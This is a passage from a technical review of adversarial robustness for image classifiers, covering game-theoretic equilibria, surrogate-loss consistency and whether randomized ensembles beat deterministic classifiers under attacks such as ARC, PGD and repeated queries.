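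At somewhat larger budgets, Dai and colleagues compare a lower bound for randomized classifiers with an upper bound for the best deterministic one. They get the upper bound by drawing points in random order and protecting each one that comes before all the points it conflicts with. The two bounds nearly coincide at small budgets, so any randomization gap there must be very small. The upper bound starts to rise sharply at about ε = 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the comparison provides little information about the gap beyond those budgets.

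Hyperedges with three or more points are common in these data sets but rarely matter. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million hyperedges of three points and 10 million of four, but adding the corresponding constraints did not change the lower bound. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) also finds that attackers often gain little from large groups. It proves that when the attacker is restricted to groups of at most L points, replacing each group of k points raises the total mass by at most k/L − 1 times that group's mass. For example, three pairs of mass m/2 can replace a group of three with mass m, which raises the total mass by m/2.

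They also say that randomized classifiers are typically unavoidable when there are many labels. This is true of a theory that must cover every data set, but the bounds of Dai and colleagues suggest that randomizing makes little difference for these images at small budgets.

At larger budgets, the linear program gives many MNIST and CIFAR-10 images a qᵢ close to 1/2, as in the triangle and the ring. This is only weak evidence of a gap, because such values can appear even when a whole-number solution is equally good. For example, if two equally likely points conflict, setting both values to 1/2 gives the same accuracy as protecting one point.

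Dai and colleagues saw a clearer sign of this gap in artificial data with three round clusters, each centred 3 units from the origin. For narrow clusters, a simple three-way deterministic classifier matched the optimum up to about ε = 2.5 and did worse beyond that. If the centres are evenly spaced, they begin to conflict at ε = 2.6, so the gap appears roughly where the triangle example predicts.

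The image results apply to the training images, not to the distribution they came from. Larger samples contain more conflicts. For the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 at ε = 3, the lowest risk rises from 0.088 with 1,000 images per digit to 0.110 with the full training set. The experiments cover only ℓ2 attackers. Under ℓ∞, only an odd hole or an odd anti-hole could produce a gap.

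## Whether training finds the optimal classifier

For two labels and a hard-budget attacker, the existence proofs guarantee an optimal deterministic classifier, but they give no practical way to find one for a neural network. The standard method, adversarial training, alternates between the two players:

1. Attack the current network by moving each training input, within the budget, to where the loss is highest.
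2. Train the network on the moved inputs with their true labels, then return to step 1.

If both steps ran to completion, each player would always play a best response to the other's last move. In practice, the attack is an approximate search by projected gradient descent, and the training step is one or a few gradient updates.

### A game in which training goes in circles

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple game in which the alternation may never settle, even though a pure equilibrium exists. The label y is 1 or −1, and the defender predicts it from the sign of a linear score w·x. A hard-budget attacker can change every feature of the input by up to ε. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. The payoff is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), plus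 a penalty on large weights, rather than the error rate.

A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its relation to the label. Suppose μᵢ is 0.01, ε is 0.02 and the defender gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.02 for + inputs and raises it by 0.02 for − inputs, so its mean for + inputs becomes −0.01. The defender trains on this data and makes the weight negative. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, which changes its mean for + inputs to 0.03, and the defender makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier never converges for certain data sets with enough non-robust features, if the penalty on weights is large enough.

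At equilibrium, the attacker moves the mean of each non-robust feature exactly to zero and pushes the other features by the full ε. The defender then gives the non-robust features no weight, so the attacker gains nothing by moving them differently. Every equilibrium has this classifier. The alternation doesn't find it because if the defender gives a non-robust feature even a tiny positive weight, the attacker's best response is to push that feature by the full 0.02. In the penalized game of Pinot and colleagues, by contrast, best responses cycle because there is no equilibrium.

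The equilibrium attack does not depend on the hinge loss. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) studied independent, normally distributed features with equal variances under the 0-1 loss. They found that the same attack, which moves each mean towards zero by ε or until it reaches zero, is optimal even when the defender may use any classifier, and that a linear classifier is optimal for the defender.

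Balcan and colleagues avoid the cycle by putting a formula for the attack into the defender's objective. The worst attack on a linear classifier lowers y(w·x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The defender can therefore minimize the average of

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε(|w₁| + ... + |w_d|))

plus the penalty on large weights. This objective takes into account how the attack will change when the weights change. Balcan and colleagues call the method "optimal adversarial training" and prove that it gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero.

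They tested both methods on artificial data with ε = 0.02. One feature matches the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 weak features have mean 0.01y and standard deviation 0.01. Ordinary adversarial training reached 100% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one, while the alternative reached 70% in both cases. For a + input, the weak features add up to about 20, with a standard deviation of only 0.45, so their sum predicts the label almost perfectly, but the attacker can lower it by 40. No classifier of any kind can have an expected accuracy above 70% under attack, because the attacker can shift the means of the weak features to zero, leaving only the feature that matches the label 70% of the time.

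The difference also appeared with linear classifiers that separate the handwritten digits 0 and 1. With ε = 64/255 and five gradient updates per attack, the alternative method reached about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, compared with about 20% for adversarial training. With one update per attack, the two methods did about equally well. Adding one more update lowered adversarial training's robust accuracy by about 10 points, and adding two lowered it by almost 20.

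This dependence on the number of updates limits what the result implies for neural networks, which are usually trained with a new attack computed before every update. If the worst attack is unique, the gradient of the loss on the attacked data is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so a small update lowers the worst-case loss. The cycle arises when the defender trains for too long against an outdated attack.

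### The smooth stand-in for the 0-1 loss

Gradient descent cannot use the 0-1 loss, because a tiny change to a network's weights almost never changes a label and the gradient is therefore almost always zero. Networks instead minimize a surrogate loss. With two labels, this is a decreasing function φ of the margin m = y·f(x), where f(x) is the network's score and a positive margin means a correct answer. The training objective under attack is

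E[ sup of φ(y·f(x′)) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ].

This changes the payoff of the game, so a network with the lowest surrogate risk need not have the lowest worst-case risk. A surrogate is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of functions that brings the surrogate risk toward its minimum also brings the worst-case risk toward its minimum. No convex loss is consistent when there is an attacker, although every convex loss with a negative slope at 0 is consistent without one.

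Frank and Niles-Weed proved that, for continuous, non-negative losses that decrease to zero, a surrogate is consistent under attack exactly when

inf over m of ( ½φ(m) + ½φ(−m) ) < φ(0).

The left side is the lowest average loss possible at a point where both labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss at that point from a score of 0. The condition therefore requires that committing to a label, with some nonzero score, give a lower average loss than staying undecided at 0. Convex losses fail this condition because the average of φ(m) and φ(−m) is never below φ(0).

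| Loss | Formula | Lowest average loss | φ(0) | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | no |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Margin loss with ρ = 1 | min(1, max(0, 1 − m)) | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 1/(1 + eᵐ⁻¹) | 0.5 | 0.731 | yes |

To see how a convex loss can fail, suppose both labels are equally common and spread evenly over the same small ball, and the attacker can move every input anywhere in the ball. The minimum worst-case risk is 1/2, which a constant classifier achieves. A function that scores 0.01 at the centre and −0.01 everywhere else has a worst-case risk of 1, because the attacker can move the negative inputs to the centre and the positive inputs away from it. Yet its hinge surrogate risk is 1.01, close to the minimum of 1, and approaches that minimum as the scores shrink towards zero. The margin loss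 rules this out, because it gives the same function a surrogate risk of 1, compared with 1/2 for a constant score of −1. However, the margin loss is flat wherever the classifier is wrong, so misclassified inputs contribute nothing to the gradient used in training.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, calls this kind of counterexample atypical. If the data has a density, common convex losses lead to an optimal classifier exactly when that classifier is unique up to degeneracy. These losses therefore work for the two bell curves when ε is below 1, but can fail for the evenly spread data in which every boundary between −ε and ε is optimal.

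Frank also bounds how quickly the worst-case risk approaches its minimum. For losses that meet the condition, the excess worst-case risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. Convex losses have a bound of the same form if some optimal attack leaves one label more likely than the other by at least a fixed margin almost everywhere. The bell curves do not meet this requirement, because after the attack the labels are almost equally likely near 0. For such data, Frank proves a bound that depends on the distribution.

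When the labels are more than 2ε apart, a simpler argument suffices. Every error has a margin of 0 or less and so a loss of at least φ(0), which gives

worst-case risk ≤ (surrogate risk under attack) / φ(0).

For the logistic loss, a surrogate risk of 0.01 under attack guarantees a worst-case risk of at most 0.0144. When labels are well separated, a convex loss therefore does not prevent a low worst-case risk, provided that training can bring the loss close to zero.

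### Different objectives for the attacker and the defender

The attacker's use of a surrogate causes a separate problem, which Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, illustrate with cross-entropy. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true label. Suppose there are ten labels and the attacker can reach two places:

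- At A, the network gives the true label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and each of the others 0.10. The answer is right, and the loss is 2.21.
- At B, the network gives the true label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71.

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks A and misses the adversarial example at B. This cannot happen with two labels, because the loss always rises as the margin falls.

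Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximize the difference between two scores, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true label. This difference is positive exactly when the network is wrong. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the attacked inputs, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The attacker runs a separate search for each wrong label, or nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, and keeps the result with the largest difference.

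The method works well as an attack. On nine of the leading CIFAR-10 networks, its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, though it used 30 steps instead of 100 and no restarts.

They also used it to train ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and compared the results with ordinary adversarial training. The comparison includes robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through training and then falls. The table gives accuracy in percent. Accuracy under attack is the lowest for any of five attacks, given first for the best version saved during training and then for the final one.

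| Training method | No attack, best version | Attacked, best version | Attacked, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 attack steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| Non-zero-sum, 10 attack steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| Non-zero-sum, 20 attack steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

The new objective almost eliminates robust overfitting, a gain of 4.7 points for the networks at the end of training with 10 attack steps. But keeping the best version from training also avoids most of that loss, and the new objective then gains only 0.7 points, or 1.6 with 20 attack steps. The attacker's surrogate therefore accounts for only a small part of the remaining errors.

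Robey and colleagues write that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" of robustness, but this claim is too strong. When a classifier mislabels an input, it gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.693. The bound for the logistic loss therefore holds for cross-entropy with any number of labels, if the attacker finds the true maximum. The guarantee is useless when the loss is high, as it is for CIFAR-10 networks under attack. Robey and colleagues' own method also leaves the defender with a convex loss, so the counterexample with two labels in one ball still applies. They leave a theoretical analysis of the method's consistency to future work.

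### How far trained networks fall short

Bhagoji and colleagues compared trained networks with the lowest worst-case risk any classifier could have on the same images. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and matched as many as possible one-to-one across the classes, pairing only images at most 2ε apart. By the optimal transport formula, the number of pairs gives the exact minimum risk. They did this for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, where those classes are cats and horses.

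With an ℓ2 attacker, the networks' error exceeded the minimum possible, and the gap grew with the attacker's budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. The networks were attacked on the same images used to calculate the minimum, so unfamiliar images cannot explain the gap. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped converging at budgets above 1.5. Yet Dai and colleagues found that the lowest possible risk on the CIFAR-10 training images is 0 even at a budget of 2, so a perfectly robust classifier of these images exists at budgets where training does not converge.

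Bhagoji and colleagues describe the classes as so well separated under an ℓ∞ attacker that the bounds are less interesting. A short calculation confirms the separation for the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Two images conflict if no colour value differs by more than 2ε = 16/255, or 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 3,072 colour values, their ℓ2 distance is then at most 0.063 × √3,072, or about 3.5. A risk of 0 at an ℓ2 budget of 2 means that training images with different labels are always more than 4 apart in ℓ2 distance, so no two of them conflict. A classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest training image in ℓ∞ distance therefore has a worst-case risk of 0 on the training set, though this is not guaranteed on new images.

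Trained networks are far from this on test images. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under attack. An adversarially trained network from 2018 had 44.04% accuracy under attack, and the best network at the time had 65.87%. The best accuracy under attack in Bunzel's survey of July 2026 is the 75.28% mentioned at the start, and the average over the 98 defended networks is 53.44%. The network that scored 75.28% gets 6.4% of the images wrong without an attack, and the attack adds 18.3 points. The most accurate ordinary network gets only 0.5% wrong without an attack.

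A missing equilibrium is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors. If images with different labels are more than 2ε apart in the whole distribution, as they are in the training set, the game over all classifiers has a pure equilibrium with no errors. This holds for any number of labels and either kind of attacker. The separation in the training set does not guarantee that unseen images are equally well separated, but images with different labels would have to lie within 2ε of each other very often to account for an error rate of almost 25%.

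Limited training data is a more plausible cause. In RobustBench's 2020 list, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with additional images has 65.87% accuracy under attack, while one trained without them has 57.14%. The limits of the architecture may also matter. Nobody knows the lowest worst-case risk that a network of a given size can reach, so mixing several networks could still help, even if it could not help a defender who could choose any classifier.

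### What a learner can find efficiently

Even if a perfectly robust classifier exists, finding it may take too many examples or too much computation. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives an example with exponentially many data points, all far apart and arbitrarily labeled. Each point can have a large safe region around it, but knowing one point's label doesn't help predict the others, so the learner needs exponentially many examples. Separation alone therefore doesn't make a robust classifier learnable. Bhagoji and colleagues also cite a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that, for some tasks, no efficient algorithm that can only request statistics about the data can learn a robust classifier.

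The learner may also need to choose a classifier from outside the original family. Lange and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro about families with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a family can produce. Given enough examples, a learner can always learn such a family robustly, but it can fail if it must output a member of the family. The theorem concerns the number of examples and does not provide a generally efficient algorithm.

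Lange and colleagues obtain an efficient algorithm by assuming that the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The two labels may have any relation to the inputs. A classifier has boundary profile K if, for every distance r, at most a share Kr of the inputs lies within r of its boundary. A single flat boundary has a K of at most about 0.8. Let opt be the lowest ordinary error rate of any classifier with boundary profile K. For an ℓ2 budget ε and a tolerance δ, the algorithm finds a classifier with an error rate of at most opt + δ, for which the share of inputs within ε of the boundary is at most a constant times Kε. Its running time is d raised to a power of about

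K²/δ² + K⁴ε²/δ⁴,

ignoring logarithmic factors. When Kε is no larger than about δ, the first term dominates, and the exponent nearly matches a known lower bound for a broad class of algorithms, even ones that do not aim for robustness.

An earlier method fits a polynomial to the labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This achieves a low error rate, but the boundary can pass close to a large share of the inputs. A natural remedy is to require that the polynomial vary little within distance ε of a typical input. However, finding the highest and lowest values of a polynomial in a ball is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra coordinate a, an idea that came from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. They require Q to rise at least as fast in a as it changes in any direction of x. For any point y within ε of x, this gives

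Q(x, −ε) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, ε).

The learner can then limit how much the polynomial varies around x without searching the ball, by keeping the two outer values close together. This makes the fitting problem convex. The actual algorithm allows small violations of the requirement and smooths the polynomial to control their effect.

The last step turns the polynomial into a deterministic classifier. As in the threshold theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, a randomly chosen threshold does well on average. But the classifier must now have both a low error rate and few inputs near its boundary, and there may be no single threshold that achieves both averages. Lange and colleagues therefore divide the input space among a few thresholds so that each contributes its proportional share of errors and of inputs near the boundary. The resulting classifier approximately matches the mixture of thresholds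 on both measures but always gives the same input the same label.

With δ set to Kε, the algorithm guarantees a worst-case risk of at most opt plus a constant times Kε. This bound may not be close to the lowest possible worst-case risk, because opt measures errors without an attack and the extra term can be large. Images also do not follow a normal distribution, and the running time is impractical for them. With 3,072 colour values, even an exponent of 4 means about 9 × 10¹³ steps.

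Testable sanitization, another approach from 2026, needs no assumption about the distribution but starts from an existing classifier. As Lange and colleagues describe it, the algorithm takes a classifier claimed to have few inputs near its boundary, and either rejects it or returns a similar classifier with a robustness guarantee. The guaranteed distance is smaller than the claimed one by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. The algorithm's creators proved that a loss of roughly this size is unavoidable without assumptions about the data.

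## What experiments with randomized classifiers have shown

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues tested their theory with a mixture of two neural networks. Their theorem pairs a classifier with the best response to the attack on it, and they approximate that pair with a method called boosted adversarial training:

1. Train a first network by adversarial training.
2. Attack the training images to fool the first network, and save the results with their true labels.
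3. Train a second network on the saved images in the ordinary way, without attacking it.

For each input, the defender then uses the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The attacker knows these probabilities. The table shows the share of test images classified correctly without an attack, under 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and under Carlini and Wagner's attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

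| Data set | Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One adversarially trained network | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | One adversarially trained network | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixture | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The mixture appears to gain 13 or 14 points under the ℓ∞ attack and lose only 2 or 3 without an attack. The theorem does not predict this gain, because it is about a penalized attacker and these figures include no penalty.

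Some of the reported accuracies are too high, assuming that the mixture's first network is as robust as the single network in the table, which had the same kind of training. An attack on the first network alone reduces that network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 42%. Even if the second network makes no errors, the mixture's accuracy is then at most 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.536, which is less than the reported 0.55. For the ℓ2 attack, the limit is 0.48 and the reported accuracy is 0.53. The attack on the mixture therefore missed errors that a simpler attack would have found.

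Meunier and colleagues found a much smaller gain in 2021. They trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. At each training step, they attacked the current mixture as a whole and updated one of its networks, and they adjusted the mixture weights at intervals. Under attack, the mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate than a single adversarially trained network, and they were no less accurate on unmodified images. Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and twelve times as long with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setup, and cautioned that the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

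### Why the first tests overstated robustness

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) traced the inflated figures to the attack. PGD needs a smooth loss, so Pinot and colleagues used it to maximize the average of the two networks' losses. But the perturbation that maximizes this average does not necessarily cause the most errors.

Suppose a mixture picks one of two classifiers by flipping a fair coin, and an input sits at the origin of a plane. The first classifier gets the input wrong if the attacker moves it at least 0.9 to the right, and the second if the attacker moves it at least 0.9 upwards. If the attacker can move the input a distance of up to 1, moving it straight right or straight up succeeds half the time. The average logistic loss is 0.54 after either move, but 0.60 after a diagonal move to (0.71, 0.71), where both classifiers are still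 right. Testing the mixture with an attack that perfectly maximizes the average loss would therefore give an accuracy of 100% on this input, when the true figure is 50%.

The gradients can also cancel. In the three-location example of Meunier and colleagues, the loss gradients of the two classifiers point in opposite directions at 0. If each classifier is used with probability 1/2, the average loss has no slope there, so a gradient attack that starts at 0 never moves.

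Searching more thoroughly does not help an attack that maximizes the wrong quantity. When Dbouk and Shanbhag ran PGD with ten random restarts against a mixture of classifiers on CIFAR-10, the measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95%, although a stronger attack should have lowered it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time, starting with the one with the largest weight. For each network, it estimates the direction of the nearest decision boundary, adds a step in that direction and scales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the new step only if the mixture's expected accuracy does not rise, and it repeats this process many times. For mixtures of linear classifiers with two labels, they prove that if every member classifies an input correctly and some perturbation within the budget fools at least one of them, ARC finds one. They also prove that PGD on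 the average loss has no such guarantee.

They then trained new mixtures using Pinot and colleagues' method and attacked them in both ways. The table gives accuracy in percent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other data sets. SVHN is a collection of house-number photos.

| Data set | One network, PGD | Mixture, PGD on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
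| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under ARC, every mixture was less robust than the single network. The same was true of four other network designs on CIFAR-10 and under ℓ2 attacks. The comparison slightly favours the single networks because they faced only PGD. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also used ARC to test one CIFAR-10 mixture with many different weightings, and its accuracy was highest when the adversarially trained network had all the weight, so the defender did best by not randomizing. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) independently broke the same defence.

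Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that an earlier method, DVERGE, had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the other two, but failed completely when the attack targeted it directly. If no perturbation could fool two of them at once, an equal mixture of the three would be right about two thirds of the time. PGD on the average loss reduced the mixture's accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. Perturbations that fool several of the networks therefore exist for most images, even though an attack on one network rarely finds them.

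### A game over a fixed list of attacks and defences

Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, made the game finite by limiting it to several published defences and several attacks. They measured the accuracy of each defence under each attack and used linear programming to solve the resulting game. The defences included adversarial training, random image transformations and networks with unusual architectures. The defender could also combine defences by majority vote or by averaging their predicted probabilities, and could randomize over all these options.

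On CIFAR-10, the solution was 63% accurate under the worst attack on the list, compared with 45% for the best single defence. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 24.5% and 11%. However, the paper's table of individual defences lists the CIFAR-10 baseline, an adversarially trained network, at 52% rather than 45%, so the gain on CIFAR-10 is either 18 or 11 points.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises to 82.31% if the defender may flag an input as adversarial instead of labelling it. This is a different game, because the defender no longer has to classify every input.

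Solving the table gives the best mixture against the listed attacks, but an attack outside the list may do better, so 63% is only an upper limit on the mixture's accuracy against a hard-budget attacker. Rathbun and colleagues were encouraged that adversarial examples for one defence fooled another only 21.62% of the time on average, but the DVERGE result shows that such a figure can be misleading. They included a new attack that targets several defences at once, but it follows a weighted sum of the defences' gradients, so it may miss errors in the same way as PGD on the average loss. Because the defender could use votes as well as random draws, the results do not show how much of the gain came from randomizing.

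### What a mixture can gain

In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out how much a mixture could gain in the best case. Let the worst-case risks of its M members be R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ ... ≤ R_M. Then every mixture of them has a worst-case risk of at least

min( R₁, R₂/2, R₃/3, ..., R_M/M ).

In the simplest case, all M members of the mixture have the same risk R, and the mixture's risk is at least R/M. At least one member has a weight of 1/M or more, so the defender uses it at least 1/M of the time. An attacker who targets only that member fools it on a share R of the data, which gives the bound. The mixture's risk equals R/M only if the weights are equal and no perturbation fools two members at once.

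The limit also shows the flaw in boosted adversarial training. Nobody attacks the second network while it trains, so its worst-case risk is about 1 and the limit becomes min(R₁, 1/2). The mixture's accuracy under attack therefore cannot exceed 50% unless the first network's already does. The first network in the CIFAR-10 mixture in the table above had an accuracy of 45.66%, so no choice of weights could have produced the reported 61.10%. The largest network that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested had an accuracy of 51.88% on its own, so adding a second network of this kind could not improve it.

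The second network in a mixture must itself be robust to be useful. If its risk is more than twice that of the first, the mixture cannot beat the first network alone. Even below that level, adding it helps only if the matching-penny gap is large enough.

Besides their rule for weighting two classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag found one for three. One of ten choices is always optimal: using a single classifier, splitting the weight equally between two, splitting it equally among all three, or giving one classifier 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. This follows because the mixture's risk is a convex function of the weights made of flat pieces, so its minimum lies at a corner where pieces meet. For larger mixtures, Dbouk and Shanbhag search for the weights with an iterative method much like the one Meunier and colleagues used for a fixed set of classifiers.

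### Training the members together

These results led Dbouk and Shanbhag to a training method called BARRE. It trains the first network by ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the one before it and trains on attacks against the whole current mixture, including itself. This keeps the new network robust while making it harder for one perturbation to fool all the members. BARRE also recomputes the mixture's weights at intervals.

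They compared BARRE with a simpler method, in which the defender adversarially trains several networks independently and then mixes them. The table gives accuracy in percent under ARC, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The mixtures have four members for ResNet-18 and five for the other two designs.

| Data set | Network design | One network | Independent mixture | BARRE mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
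| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV1 | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 17.69 | 19.65 | 21.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV1 | 23.45 | 25.74 | 27.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 24.15 | 26.73 | 26.93 |

The BARRE experiments are the best evidence that mixtures of neural networks can beat their members, since they used the same attack on every classifier and it was designed for mixtures. On CIFAR-10 the BARRE mixtures gain 3.4 to 5.4 points. Most of this comes from mixing robust networks, and the special training adds 0.3 to 1.6 points. The gains are far below the theoretical limit. If all five ResNet-20 networks were as robust as the first and no perturbation fooled more than one of them, the mixture's accuracy would be about 88%, not 47%. Dbouk and Shanbhag explain that attacks on one network tend to work on others too.

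The mixtures do not beat deterministic combinations of several networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared BARRE with MRBoost, the method from *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, which runs all the networks on every image and averages their scores. With four networks on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Network design | MRBoost, deterministic | BARRE, randomized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 46.34 | 46.44 |
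| MobileNetV1 | 49.36 | 49.38 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.15 | 52.13 |

The accuracies differ by at most 0.1 points, so the practical benefit of randomizing in these experiments is that it takes less computation per image. A deterministic defender could also use a single larger network, which Dbouk and Shanbhag found can match MRBoost's robustness with the same amount of computation.

### An attacker who can try again

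These experiments all measure the average error on a single try. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, object that many attackers can submit the same input repeatedly and need only one success. If a randomized classifier labels an attacked input correctly with probability p on each independent try, it gets all N tries right with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.5, the attacker succeeds at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97. Lucas and colleagues call this effect the "Nag Factor".

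They compare a randomized classifier with a version that fixes its random draws in advance, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an input. For an input chosen without regard to the draws, both versions have the same expected accuracy on the first try, but the fixed version does better on average after several.

If the random draws are fixed, an attacker who knows them can choose the input to suit them. If the classifier is instead drawn afresh for each input, the defender may be more robust on the first try, because the attacker has to guess which classifier will be drawn. For example, suppose each of two classifiers has a worst-case risk of 0.40. A single perturbation fools both on 30% of the data. On another 6% the attacker can fool either but not both at once, and on a further 4% for each classifier the attacker can fool only that one. If the defender picks each classifier with equal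 probability, the risk on one try is 0.30 + 0.14/2 = 0.37, which is better than either classifier alone. With two tries, the attacker succeeds three quarters of the time on the 14% where no perturbation fools both, so the risk rises to 0.405, which is slightly worse than either classifier alone. With unlimited retries, it approaches 0.44.

In general, an attacker with unlimited retries can fool a mixture on any input where at least one of its members is vulnerable. A mixture can therefore never be more robust to such an attacker than its most robust member.

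The average error is still the right measure when each input counts only once. A spammer who sends each message to one recipient cares about the share that gets through, so a filter that stops half the messages halves the damage. Lucas and colleagues limit the objection to settings where queries are easy to make and carry little risk, and where a success is worth a lot. It doesn't apply if a bank freezes an account after one rejected transaction, because the attacker can't keep trying.

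Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness contributes to the robustness of three published defences that add random noise to an image before classifying it. The first, randomized smoothing, takes a majority vote over many noisy copies, normally 100. Reusing the same noise for every image made no difference under PGD once the vote included about five copies. When the attacker could retry, however, accuracy fell steadily with fresh noise, even with 100 copies, but stayed the same with fixed noise. The second defence, which uses an energy-based model to clean the noisy image, was also about as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise.

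The third result is less clear. DiffPure, which removes the noise with an image-generating diffusion model, had 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three gave the same accuracy as fresh noise. Most of the robustness comes from the deterministic cleaning step, as Lucas and colleagues conclude, but a loss of 21 points does not fit their broader claim that making a defence deterministic leaves it just as robust. The attack may have handled the changing noise poorly, which would make the 88% figure too high.

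Repeated queries can also help an attacker prepare. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker submitted each test input several times and discarded those that received inconsistent answers. This raised its measured success rate by 16.7% compared with an attacker who ignored the randomness.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not established that randomized classifiers are more robust than the best deterministic ones. For example, randomizing lowered the error only slightly in Fenaux and colleagues' 2025 ImageNet game.

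In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers on different subsets of the input features and used a random selection of about a third of the classifiers for each query. The attacker could see only the predicted labels and searched for the decision boundary by trial and error. The attack succeeded 32.49% of the time with random selection and 35.63% without it, and accuracy on unmodified data was 96.5% in both cases. The attacker also needed more queries than for an ordinary classifier in 78.08% of cases with random selection, compared with 65.50% without it.

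The experiment used only 600 artificial data points, so a difference of 3 percentage points corresponds to fewer than 20 of them. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test their method on real data and compare it with other robust classifiers. The search they used relies on consistent answers, so an attacker who repeated each query and took the most common label might do better.

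*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports higher accuracies for a randomized network on CIFAR-10, with 76.10% under 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD and 81.81% under Square Attack, which uses the network's scores but not its gradients. The first figure is slightly above the 75.28% of the best deterministic network in Bunzel's survey, but that network faced the stronger AutoAttack. The paper warns that tests overestimate the robustness of randomized defences if the attack does not account for the randomness, and it includes a version of AutoAttack that averages over random draws. Accuracy under PGD kept falling as the number of steps increased, so a longer attack might reduce it below 76.10%.

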